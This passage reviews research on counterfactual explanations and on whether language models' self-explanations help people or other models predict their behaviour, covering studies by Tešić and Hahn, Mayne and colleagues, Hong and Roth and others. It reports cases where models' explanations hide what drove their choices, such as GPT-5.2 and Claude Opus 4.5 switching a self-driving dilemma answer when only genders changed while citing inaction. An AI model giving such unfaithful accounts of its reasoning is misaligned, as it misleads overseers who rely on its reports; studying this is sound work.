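Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested whether people distinguish the two. They asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. One group saw only a list of nine factors. Another group also learned that an AI system using these factors predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group saw the list, the prediction and a counterfactual explanation for each factor, such as that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned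 an office plant. Some of the factors plausibly raise pay, such as an advanced degree. Others more likely result from high pay, such as renting a penthouse, and some have no obvious connection to pay.

Participants rated from 0 to 100 how well each factor predicted a higher salary, and whether they would recommend that Tom adopt it in the hope of earning more. People who saw the explanations recommended the changes more strongly than the other two groups did. Their ratings of how well the factors predicted salary were no higher than those of people who had seen only the AI's prediction, so the explanations seem to have changed their beliefs about what causes higher pay. Ratings for a degree and for the choice between public and private sector hardly changed, probably because people already thought these affect pay.

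Tešić and Hahn describe the effect as relatively small and their first experiment as underpowered, but they repeated it with 271 people and found the effect again. Half of these participants also read a note explaining that AI systems learn correlations and that a correlated factor need not cause higher pay. With the note, recommendations in the explanation group fell to about the level of the groups that had seen only the prediction, and a one-paragraph warning like this takes little effort to add. The participants were lay people advising an imaginary friend about a familiar subject, and the researchers invented the explanations. A cardiologist knows that treating chest pain doesn't cure heart disease, but she may be less sure whether changing an unfamiliar variable in a risk model would lower the risk. Tešić and Hahn expect the effect to be at least as large where people know less.

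Features that cannot change independently cause a related problem. Wachter and colleagues also generated explanations for a model of diabetes risk that uses age, body mass index and number of pregnancies, among other features. Their method treats these features as independent, although a 14-year-old cannot have had six pregnancies. Tešić and Hahn report that the vast majority of algorithms for generating counterfactuals ignore how features affect each other in the world.

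Wachter and colleagues defend the simplification of changing one feature while holding the others fixed. Counterfactuals can be used to find errors in a record, and a typing mistake in someone's income doesn't change his age. They also argue that an accurate causal model is very hard to build and harder to explain to lay people. However, they suggest changing some features together, such as income and career, so that the altered case is realistic.

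Whether to change features separately depends on the supervisor's question. A compliance officer who asks whether age affects the heart-disease model's prediction should change age alone. A clinician who wants to know what the model will predict for this man in twenty years should also change his blood pressure and cholesterol, since they will probably be different by then. If the edited profile is unlike any real patient, the result still shows how the model responds to that profile, but it may reveal little about its predictions for the clinic's patients.

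### Asking a language model for its own counterfactual

Wachter's search suits models with a fixed list of numerical inputs. A language model takes free text as input, which people can edit in endless ways, so a simple alternative is to ask the model what would have changed its answer. A tester can easily check the reply by entering the altered case in a new conversation. If the answer changes, the counterfactual is valid.

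Minimality is much harder to check, because the tester has to know the smallest change that would have altered the decision. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) solved this by running models on every possible case in three simple tasks. The heart-disease task had 11 ages, two sexes, eight blood pressures and 11 cholesterol levels, which makes 1,936 possible patients. The other two tasks concerned income and house prices. With a model's answer for every patient, the researchers could find the nearest one who got the opposite answer and compare that patient with the one the model had proposed.

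They measured distance by dividing the change in each feature by that feature's full range, then averaging the results. Suppose a model outputs "no" for a man of 45 with a blood pressure of 130 and a cholesterol of 195, and would output "yes" if he were 60. Ages run from 30 to 80, so the change is 15/50 for age and 0 for sex, blood pressure and cholesterol, an average of 0.075. If the model instead generates a counterfactual in which the man is 80 with a blood pressure of 180 and a cholesterol of 300, the distance is about 0.53. The excess distance is the difference between these two distances, about 0.45.

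Mayne and colleagues used two prompts to get counterfactuals from seven models. The first requested only a revised case that would have received the other answer. The second requested the smallest such revision and explained the distance measure. These are the results for heart disease, with excess distance averaged over valid counterfactuals only.

| Model | Any change: valid | Any change: excess distance | Smallest change: valid | Smallest change: excess distance | Smallest change: exactly minimal |
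|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 0.19 | 32% | 0.01 | 16% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 0.30 | 25% | 0.01 | 11% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 94% | 0.41 | 34% | 0.02 | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 91% | 0.30 | 25% | 0.01 | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 0.47 | 23% | 0.07 | 10% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 0.34 | 19% | 0.01 | 10% |
| o3 | 100% | 0.50 | 32% | 0.02 | 18% |

When the models were free to choose, they nearly always proposed a patient who got the other answer, but usually one very different from the original. OpenAI's o3 chose a patient at one of the dataset's extremes in 34% of its heart-disease counterfactuals. When asked for the smallest change, the models mostly changed too little, so between two-thirds and four-fifths of these explanations were false. Mayne's blog post, also called *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, gives the example of a man with a blood pressure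 of 135 whose result would change at 110. An explanation that gives 80 is true but not very informative. If it gives 130 instead, a clinician might prescribe a drug for a small reduction and find that the model's answer hasn't changed.

The pattern held for 20 different wordings of each prompt and for three other measures of distance, which the researchers tried with Llama on the house-price task. Unstable answers do not seem to be the cause, since 91.4% of Llama's invalid counterfactuals on the income question stayed invalid under all 50 rewordings. Poor arithmetic does not fully explain the pattern either, since o3 correctly picked the nearest of four cases in all 1,000 trials of a separate test.

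The models don't seem to try to predict their own answers. Mayne and colleagues read 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's chains of thought and found that it reasoned about the boundary of some external model, which it had no means of checking. They then gave it a six-step plan that included imagining each candidate case as a new prompt and predicting its own response. It followed the plan, but validity on house prices rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and it often predicted its own responses incorrectly.

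These tasks have at most four features, and Mayne and colleagues expect models to do worse on realistic cases. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for current models. The measure of excess distance leaves out every invalid counterfactual. Some of these may have fallen just short of the boundary and could still show a supervisor roughly where it is.

### When the other answer is easy to guess

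Validity depends heavily on the task. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested seven models on six datasets. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, most validity scores were in single digits. One likely reason is that a yes-or-no question has only two possible answers, while the answer to an edited math problem can be any number. They also scored the counterfactuals with and without the model's original prediction in the conversation. A model that can see its earlier answer may be influenced by it, and Mayne and colleagues cite this work when they insist on a fresh conversation.

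*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from two families, with between one billion and somewhat over 70 billion parameters. Each model judged film reviews and decided whether one sentence follows from another, then edited the text to reverse its own judgement. Larger models succeeded more often, and each doubling in size was associated with a rise of about 12 percentage points in the share of successful edits. Mayne and colleagues saw no clear relation between a model's general ability and its performance, but their smallest model had 27 billion parameters and their tasks were different.

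A model may also need little self-knowledge to succeed on film reviews. If it replaces "terrible" with "great", nearly any competent reader will change their verdict, so the model only has to know how reviews work. The heart-disease profiles are harder, because nobody can tell from medical knowledge alone whether a particular model changes its prediction at 55 or at 60. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how similar the edited text was to the original, but did not search for the smallest edit that would have worked.

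In one condition, the model first had to name the key evidence for its judgement and then edit that evidence. The edits became smaller and overlapped more with the passages that human annotators had marked as important, but they changed the model's answer less often. A supervisor judging by eye would prefer these explanations to the more faithful ones, just as the cardiologist preferred the medically sound explanation to the true one about age.

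Training can somewhat improve the counterfactuals that models write. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MACRO*, had four models with 4 to 12 billion parameters write several counterfactuals for each text, in seven languages. They scored each attempt by whether it changed the model's own label and how little it altered the text, then trained the model to prefer its best attempt to its worst. Validity was on average 12.55% higher, in relative terms, than with a step-by-step prompting method, and the edited texts stayed about as close to the originals. For the smaller Gemma 3 model, validity rose from 62% to 68% on one dataset and from 53% to 60% on the other. Training did not remove the trade-off between validity and closeness to the original. For Chinese texts, one Qwen model's edits stayed closer to the original after training, but its validity on one dataset fell from 81% to 72%.

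Mayne suspects that models do badly because ordinary training rewards them little for learning about their own behaviour, and he proposes new training objectives that would reward it. *Would this change your answer?* supports this idea, since models trained to predict whether an edit would change their behaviour also improved in settings they had not been trained on.

Until that works reliably, a supervisor can treat a model's counterfactual as a suggestion and test it. If the heart-disease model's counterfactual is that the answer would have been yes for a man of 80 with very high blood pressure, she can run that profile. If the answer is yes, she resets the blood pressure to the patient's own value and lowers the age a few years at a time until the answer returns to no. She may need a dozen runs to find the age at which this patient's answer switches, and a few dozen more to see whether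 it switches at the same age for others.

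## Experiments in which language models predict another model from its explanation

A supervisor could skip many test runs if she could predict their results from the model's explanation. In experiments that test this, the predictor is often another language model rather than a person, because people are slow and expensive.

With the heart-disease model, the experiment goes as follows.

1. The target model reads the profile of the man between 40 and 50, answers no and explains its answer.
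2. The tester chooses a counterfactual, such as the same man between 60 and 70.
3. The predictor reads the original profile, the target model's answer and the counterfactual, and predicts the target model's answer for the older man.
4. The predictor makes the prediction again, but this time it also reads the explanation.
5. The target model judges the older man, and the tester compares both predictions with its answer.

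If the explanation cites only the normal readings, the predictor will probably predict another no and be wrong. An explanation that cites his age gives it a reason to predict a yes.

### Precision, generality and gain

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* introduced two scores for explanations in free prose. Simulation precision is the share of correct predictions among the counterfactuals that the explanation covers:

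precision = correct predictions ÷ counterfactuals for which the explanation implies an answer

Suppose the heart-disease model's explanation is that it answers no for men under 50 with normal readings, and the tester writes ten altered profiles. Six describe such men, and the other four describe women. The explanation doesn't cover women, so the tester drops those four. If the model answers no for five of the six men, the explanation's precision is 83%.

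An explanation could reach 100% by covering almost nothing. Simulation generality therefore measures how varied the covered cases are:

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of covered counterfactuals

One measure of similarity is the share of words two questions have in common. "Humans do not consume meat" covers more varied questions than "Muslims do not consume pork", so it scores higher on generality even though it is false.

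High precision doesn't show that the explanation helped. If the model answers no to five out of six younger men anyway, a predictor can reach 83% by always predicting no. Later experiments therefore compare the predictor's accuracy with and without the explanation:

simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

The same gain means more when there was less room for improvement. Mayne and colleagues allow for this in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* by dividing the gain by the largest gain possible:

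normalized gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For example, a predictor gets 70 of 100 answers right without explanations and 80 right with them, a gain of 10 percentage points. Errors fell from 30 to 20, so the normalized gain is 10 ÷ 30, or 33%. A normalized gain of 100% means every prediction became correct, zero means no benefit, and a negative gain means the predictor did worse with the explanations.

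The normalized gain becomes unstable when the baseline is high. One extra correct prediction in 100 raises it by about 3 points from a baseline of 70%, but by 20 points from a baseline of 95%. Both gains are also net figures. A rise from 70 to 80 correct predictions in 100 could mean that explanations corrected ten predictions and made none wrong, or that they corrected 25 and made 15 wrong. In the second case, a supervisor who relied on the explanations would be misled 15 times in 100.

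### What distorts the score

An explanation may contain the answer that the predictor has to guess. This problem is worst when the predictor has to guess the model's answer to the same case the explanation is about. For example, "These readings rule out heart disease" reveals that the model answered no without showing how it reached that answer. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed a score that measures how much explanations help an observer while controlling for this leakage.

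Asking about a counterfactual prevents the most obvious leaks, because a no for the younger man doesn't settle the answer for the older one. The explanation can still reveal some information about the second answer when the two cases share a lot of material. But stating the second answer can be legitimate. If "The answer would be yes if he were 65" is true, it tells the supervisor what they wanted to know.

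Counterfactual questions can also end up testing general knowledge. Mayne and colleagues take an example from earlier work in which a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains that it compared their weights. The counterfactual question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, the predictor has to know what weight the target model would give for a dollar bill. The explanation doesn't include that information, so a wrong prediction doesn't show that the explanation was unfaithful.

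An explanation can also raise the score by supplying general knowledge. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical explanation method that only produces calculus lessons. If the target model is usually right about calculus, these lessons would help a predictor, even though they contain nothing about the model. Similarly, an essay on the risk factors for heart disease could help a predictor anticipate a medical model's answers.

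Edits, like counterfactual explanations, can produce cases unlike any real one. When Mayne and colleagues applied an existing method that changes one concept at a time, it produced a breast cancer patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later, and an executive earning less than $3,000 a month. Changing a single feature also can't show whether an explanation captures how features work together, such as when age affects the prediction only if the ST segment is flat.

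Finally, the target model's answers may be partly random. If it answers yes to the older man's profile in 80% of runs, even the best prediction will be wrong one time in five. The tester could mistake these errors for a fault in the explanation. A perfectly faithful explanation would mention the uncertainty, but Mayne and colleagues report never seeing one that did.

### The first results, from 2023

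*Do Models Explain Themselves?* tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have since replaced. In one task, the models answered yes/no questions that require several facts, such as whether a monkey would outlive a human. In the other, they chose which of two replies to an online post people would prefer. A language model wrote up to ten counterfactuals for each explanation.

People recruited online who had passed a qualifying exam made the predictions for the yes/no questions. They had to infer only what the explanation implied, using common sense for anything it didn't cover. GPT-4 made the predictions for the other task.

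In one case, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It gave the reasonable explanation that most Moroccans are Muslim and that people there do not commonly eat pork. This explanation was misleading about GPT-4 itself, because a reader would expect the model to answer that pork belly is also hard to find there, and it answered that pork belly is not hard to find.

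Precision averaged about 80% on the yes/no questions, so about one inference in five was wrong. It was somewhat higher for GPT-4 than for GPT-3.5, and writing the explanation before or after the answer made no clear difference. Precision was 89% on the preference task, although the models did worse at the task itself than at the yes/no questions. Nobody measured how well the predictors did without explanations, so these figures don't show how much the explanations helped.

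The researchers checked that precision could pick out bad explanations. They took yes/no questions that the model had answered correctly and made it argue for the other answer. Precision was 83.4% for the normal explanations and 38.2% for the forced ones, which is worse than the 50% expected from a coin toss. This is a fairly easy check, however, because the forced explanations support the opposite of the model's real answer. It doesn't show that the score would detect an explanation that is mostly right but leaves out one decisive feature.

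Separately, people rated how factually correct and coherent the explanations were. These ratings had almost no relation to precision, with correlations of 0.01 to 0.02. Noise alone does not explain this, because different people's ratings of the same explanations correlated at nearly 0.4. Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore make them more agreeable but no better for predicting the model.

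Mills and colleagues made a harder test, a benchmark of yes/no questions on 12 topics relevant to AI safety, such as hiring decisions and power-seeking. GPT-4 had to predict the probability that a target model would answer yes. For each question, it saw ten similar questions with the target model's answers, either alone or with explanations. It never saw an explanation of the answer it had to predict, since that could give the answer away. They also avoided questions with objectively correct answers, so that explanations couldn't help GPT-4 just by teaching it a subject such as calculus.

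The researchers compared four kinds of explanation: counterfactuals, the model's own rationales, and two methods that score parts of the input. Averaged over all topics, predictions were no better with any of them than without explanations. GPT-4, the predictor, did improve when the researchers gave it explanations they knew to be true, so it was capable of using a good one.

The target models had only 3 and 7 billion parameters and may have been poor at explaining themselves. The baseline was also unusually strong, because the predictor was given ten of the target model's answers to similar questions, which provide a lot of information about the model. That baseline is the relevant comparison for a supervisor who has a log of past decisions, and a few well-chosen past cases might help her as much as an explanation would.

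### Eighteen models and real records

The strongest evidence in favour of self-explanations comes from experiments that Mayne and colleagues ran in January 2026. They tested 18 models from five families (Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3) on cases from seven public datasets. Three of the datasets are medical and cover heart disease, diabetes and the return of breast cancer. Three others cover employees who may quit, people's incomes and customers' responses to a bank's marketing. The last consists of moral dilemmas for self-driving cars.

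The researchers used other records from the same dataset as counterfactuals rather than inventing edits. Each counterfactual differed from the original in at most two features, and the researchers balanced each set so that it contained both outcomes. They generated the moral dilemmas differently because those have no fixed list of features. They took 1,000 pairs from each dataset, 7,000 in all. Five models served as predictors.

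On average, explanations made predictions more accurate for all 18 models. Predictors were right in 64 to 75% of cases without explanations and in 70 to 82% with them. The gain ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the normalized gain from 11.0 to 36.5%. The last column below shows how often all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation.

| Target model | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Normalized gain | All five predictors wrong |
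|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

The smallest models explained themselves worst, but beyond a modest size, more capable models did no better. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, had the highest normalized gain. Giving models more time to reason made little difference. For the Qwen models, the explanation addressed to the user was more useful than the chain of thought, which was on average more than five times as long. Mayne and colleagues suggest that the relevant information may be harder to find in the longer text.

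Randomness in the target models accounts for only part of the remaining errors. The researchers ran two models many times on every counterfactual and calculated the score of a predictor that knew each model's more frequent answer and always chose it. This gave a maximum normalized gain of 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual gains with the explanations were 35.6% and 34.9%, less than half of the maximum for each model.

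The gain also depended on the predictor. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the five, improved from 79.4% to 84.2%, while Qwen 3 32B improved from 65.0% to 76.9%. The normalized gains were about 23% and 34%, so the stronger predictor improved less even after accounting for its higher baseline.

One reason may be that the weaker predictors expected the target model's answer to change too often. When the answer stayed the same, Qwen 3 32B wrongly predicted a change 39% of the time without the explanation and 20% of the time with it. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 17% and 12%. Mayne and colleagues see this as a useful correction of the predictor's errors. But a supervisor who already knows that the model's answers rarely change between similar patients wouldn't need that correction, so the explanations would help her less than the average suggests.

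A model's answers can be predictable and still be wrong. On the heart-disease profiles, the target models diagnosed only 48 to 61% of cases correctly, at best a little better than a coin toss.

The models also stated their confidence. Across all models, explanations helped most when stated confidence was high (a gain of 11.9 points) and least when it was low (4.5 points). But high-confidence answers were not more accurate. For the proprietary models at least, a supervisor could use stated confidence as a rough guide to whether the explanation is informative, but should not use it to judge whether the model's answer about the patient is correct.

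### When every predictor is misled

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong after reading it, which happened in 5 to 15% of cases. The label is somewhat too strong, because their definition doesn't require any predictor to have been right before reading the explanation. Some of these cases would have been hard to predict anyway, and in some the target model may have given an unusual answer by chance.

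In other cases, a model's later choice clearly contradicts its explanation. In one moral dilemma, the brakes of a self-driving car have failed. It can continue into a barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that staying on course is generally better than swerving into people. When the researchers swapped the genders, so that continuing would kill four women and swerving would kill four men, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and made the same switch.

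Both models chose the option that killed the men each time, and neither explanation gave gender as a reason. A supervisor who had read about the principle of inaction would have had no warning that changing only the genders would change the models' choice. The example has one answer per version, so it can't show how often the models would switch, but a tester could find out in a few minutes by repeating the question.

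In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000 a year, and explained that her job as an executive was the main factor. It predicted the opposite for a Black, divorced woman with the same job, age and education. Its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. A compliance officer would want to know which of the two mattered, but can't tell from this pair because both differ. Counterfactuals taken from real records are plausible, but they don't always isolate the feature that a regulation covers.

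Such cases were not part of a general pattern of concealing bias. In the income data, predictors were no more likely to be misled when race, sex or age had changed than when they hadn't. The risk rose most with features relevant to the task, such as education. In the breast cancer data, highly misleading explanations were 1.83 times as common as usual when the change involved whether the patient had received radiation therapy. The models seem to have had more trouble describing how they used complicated medical and economic information than reporting that they used sensitive traits. However, these averages can hide individual cases like the two above.

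Results also varied widely between datasets, with a normalized gain of 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, explanations from all the Gemma models and the two smallest Qwen models made predictors significantly less accurate. The normalized gain for Gemma 3 12B was −30.4%, which at a baseline of 70% would mean a fall of about nine percentage points in accuracy.

Models may be worse at explaining ethical choices than medical ones, and earlier work also suggests this. But Mayne and colleagues warn that the datasets differ in too many ways to say why the results differ. Whatever the reason, a hospital can't assume that a model that explains its diabetes predictions well will also explain well how it ranks patients for a scarce treatment.

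### Does a model know more about itself than other models do?

The gains might not depend on self-knowledge, because any sensible explanation of the same answer may help a predictor. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer to the same case. The predictor still had to predict the original target model.

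| Family of target model | Normalized gain, own explanation | Normalized gain, another model's explanation | Advantage in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

(The advantages were calculated from unrounded figures.) In all five families, self-explanations helped predictors more than another model's explanations did, even when the other model was stronger. For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a woman in an entry-level sales job would soon leave the company. GPT-5.2's explanation put the most weight on her short time there, while Sonnet's emphasised her low pay for someone of her age and education. In the counterfactual, she had been there longer and had a postgraduate degree. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would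 stay and Sonnet that she would leave, as their explanations implied. All five predictors were right when they read the target model's own explanation and wrong when they read the other model's.

Across the experiment, however, the other model's explanation provided 88 to 95% of the benefit of a self-explanation. The self-explanation's advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 points in normalized gain amounts to roughly one extra correct prediction in every 100 or 200. Another model could therefore have supplied most of the helpful information in a self-explanation while knowing nothing about the target model except its answer.

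Mayne and colleagues interpret the remaining advantage as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model has information about itself that an outside observer of its inputs and outputs lacks. Part of the advantage could come from models reading their own chains of thought, but the Gemma models still had an advantage without producing a chain of thought before answering.

This conclusion goes beyond what the experiment showed. The other model had explained its own answer to a single case and had never seen the target model's other answers, so it was not really an observer of the target model. A fairer comparison would use a model that studied several hundred of those answers before writing its explanation. Self-explanations might also predict better for a simpler reason. If a model has learned in training to associate short tenure with leaving, that association can shape both its prediction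 and its description of what makes employees leave. The two would then match even if the model had no access to how it reached the prediction.

The source of the advantage hardly matters to a supervisor who only wants good predictions. It matters more to anyone who hopes self-explanations will reveal things that outside testing can't, and an advantage this small is weak support for that hope.

### Summaries and medical advice

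These experiments all use questions with two possible answers, but many models produce free text, and no one can predict a whole paragraph word for word. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore break an explanation into separate points and measure its precision, the share of those points that appear in the text the model writes for a new case. For example, if a model explains that a news summary should include the key event and any important quotations, its summary of another article that has both should include both.

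GPT-4 Turbo summarised news articles and gave medical suggestions in response to patients' questions from a Taiwanese health website, and students checked the results. Precision was 0.81 to 0.89 for the summaries and 0.51 to 0.59 for the medical suggestions. In a larger test, GPT-4 Turbo checked the results of three other models, which scored 0.66 to 0.93 on summaries and 0.46 to 0.66 on medical suggestions.

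Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models explain skills better than they explain the use of knowledge, because a small change to a medical question can call for completely different advice. They imagine a user who gets chest pain during exercise. A model might advise him to warm up properly, but if he adds that he recently started taking a high-caffeine supplement, the model might instead advise him to stop taking it.

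Two problems weaken the comparison between the tasks. The score for summaries has no baseline without explanations, and almost anyone would expect a news summary to mention the key event, even without an explanation. Errors in the procedure also affected the medical score. GPT-4 Turbo divided 96% of the summary explanations into points correctly, but only 57% of the medical ones. In one medical case, it listed a possible cause, asthma brought on by heat, as a symptom that the patient had reported. It also invented medical counterfactuals to which the explanation applied in only 52 of 90 attempts.

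As a check, the researchers gave the model its earlier explanation while it wrote the new answer, and precision rose to 1.00. They take this to mean that the low medical scores come from the model's behaviour, not a fault in the scoring. The check does show that the method gives high scores to advice that follows the explanation. A clinician can conclude that the model's explanation of its advice for one patient is a poor guide to its advice for the next, even if the exact scores are uncertain.

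### Sentences, single words and reasoning

An explanation can be a model's own account, or it can be a feature attribution, which is made from outside the model by changing parts of the input and recording how much the output changes. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) compared the two kinds in the same prediction test. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered a question about a Wikipedia passage, and GPT-5 mini then predicted the model's answer to another question about the same passage. The test used 1,204 such pairs of questions.

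Hong and Roth used a fixed template to turn the attributions into text, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", followed by the passage's most influential sentence. The table shows how much each explanation raised the share of predictions that exactly matched the target model's answer.

| Explanation | Gain in points, range over three models |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |
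| Most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Most influential sentence and word | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Rationale written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Attribution reworded by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

A single word out of context gave the predictor almost no information. The reworded version was more fluent than the template but much less useful, so a supervisor shouldn't assume that a more fluent explanation is more informative. A quoted sentence chosen by an outside method also did better than the rationale the model wrote after answering.

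Reading Llama's chain of thought raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy at predicting Llama by 24.0 points, and at predicting the other two models by an average of 18.2 points. About three-quarters of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage and the task, which helps to predict any competent model.

Some of it also looks like leakage. In Hong and Roth's example of a success, the follow-up question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The chain of thought already states that the passage doesn't mention this office, only an Office of Western Medicine. The predictor had guessed a date, but after reading this it correctly predicted that the target model would give no answer.

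Hong and Roth reply that leakage alone can't easily account for another of their results. They trained small student models to imitate each target model, with and without its explanations, and then tested the students without explanations. Chains of thought were the only explanations that consistently improved the students.

Mayne and colleagues had found the opposite ranking, with explanations written for the user above chains of thought. But their prompt asked for a detailed assessment and a list of the most important factors, while Hong and Roth asked for a concise justification. The counterfactuals in Mayne and colleagues' study also described a slightly different case, whereas Hong and Roth asked a new question about the same text. The best form of explanation seems to depend on the task and the wording of the request, so a hospital would have to compare the options on its own cases.

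### What model predictors can't show about people

The main evidence for using models as predictors is their agreement with people. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* measured this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. On the yes/no questions, kappa was 0.50 between two people and 0.49 between GPT-4 and people. On the preference task, the figures were 0.27 and 0.30. GPT-4 therefore agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, but people did not agree with each other very well. Mills and colleagues also found that their automated results were broadly consistent with human ones, with some disagreements, and concluded that models should complement human tests, not replace them.

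Agreement about what an explanation implies also doesn't show how much people would gain from it. The gain depends just as much on how well they predict without the explanation, and a cardiologist's baseline could be quite different from a language model's. Language models learn from similar text, so one may be good at guessing another's answers. The cardiologist may instead predict the correct diagnosis, and so be wrong whenever the model is. Explanations could then help her more than they helped the language models. But if she has worked with the system for a year, they could help her less, just as they helped the stronger predictors less.

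The predictors also had instructions that a supervisor wouldn't have. In one prompt, Mayne and colleagues presented the target model as a human analyst and asked the predictor to follow the analyst's reasoning even where it disagreed. A clinician may not follow an explanation she finds medically weak. She may also skim explanations or stop reading them after many patients, whereas a model processes all 7,000 explanations the same way.

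The predictors also did not have to act on their predictions. The scores count every wrong prediction equally, but in a clinic some errors are more harmful than others. A clinician who wrongly expects the model to miss a patient's illness may lose a few minutes examining him herself, whereas one who wrongly expects the model to catch it may not examine him at all.

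## Experiments with people as predictors and decision-makers

Explanations from the same model helped people predict its answers much less than they helped language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 student volunteers to predict the answers of a "robot", which was really GPT-4. The volunteers saw a yes/no question, the robot's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted the robot's answer to the follow-up. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and wrote a short reason for each prediction. They did this first without explanations and then with GPT-4's explanation of its original answer.

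One of the questions was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. GPT-4 answered no, explaining that Oscars have the wrong shape and weight and that the game would probably damage them. In the follow-up question, someone has altered the Oscars to match the size, shape and weight of real pins. The game might still damage them, so a reader could use GPT-4's explanation to predict either answer.

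The experiment used 50 original questions with seven follow-ups each. Three language models each wrote one follow-up freely, and the other four follow-ups changed the original question in a set way. The table shows how often people correctly predicted GPT-4's answer. Each percentage is based on 100 predictions, except those in the last row.

| Follow-up question | Without explanation | With explanation | Change in points |
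|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% | −2 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% | +1 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% | 0 |
| Reverses a condition, as with the altered Oscars | 36% | 40% | +4 |
| Adds supporting facts | 76% | 82% | +6 |
| Replaces the key term with a related one | 76% | 80% | +4 |
| Strengthens or weakens a word such as "all" | 82% | 84% | +2 |
| All follow-ups | 61.4% | 63.4% | +2.0 |

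Average confidence rose from 3.21, just above "moderately confident", to 4.38, well above "confident". The explanations therefore made people much more confident but hardly more accurate. This leaves a supervisor worse off in one respect, because she has less reason to run a test.

Even the small gain in accuracy is uncertain. The net gain is about 15 correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance if the explanations also led people to change many correct predictions to wrong ones. Everyone saw the explanations on the second attempt, so some of the change in accuracy or confidence may come from thinking about the questions twice.

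The volunteers' written reasons suggest when explanations helped. People did well when the explanation contained a criterion they could apply to the follow-up. One volunteer read that eligible American students can get free or cheaper school lunches, and inferred that GPT-4 would not think many students are guaranteed lunch. When the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation hadn't covered, people had to guess. Some explanations led people away from a correct prediction. After reading a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs, one volunteer concluded that the model would judge police work dangerous, although the comparison didn't show whether it would.

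### Why the language models seemed to gain so much more

Hong and Roth gave the same kind of task to two language models, the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo and the stronger GPT-4.1. On average, explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger model's by about 15. Scoring accounts for much of the difference between these gains and the 2-point gain for people. The models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while people had to choose yes or no even when they had no idea.

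The weaker model's results on reversed conditions, with GPT-4's chains of thought as explanations, show how much this matters. Explanations raised the share of cases in which it guessed from 41% to 76%, but the share of those guesses that were right barely changed, from 83% to 84%. Its score rose from 34% to 65% mainly because it guessed more often. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined to guess, its score would have risen from about 63% to 76%, a gain of 13 points instead of 31.

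The models were also poor substitutes for the people. GPT-3.5 Turbo's predictions matched people's about 60% of the time and GPT-4.1's about 57%, while random guessing would produce 50% agreement. This result is much less encouraging than the agreement between GPT-4 and people in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, and it suggests that researchers who use models as predictors need to check them against people on each new task.

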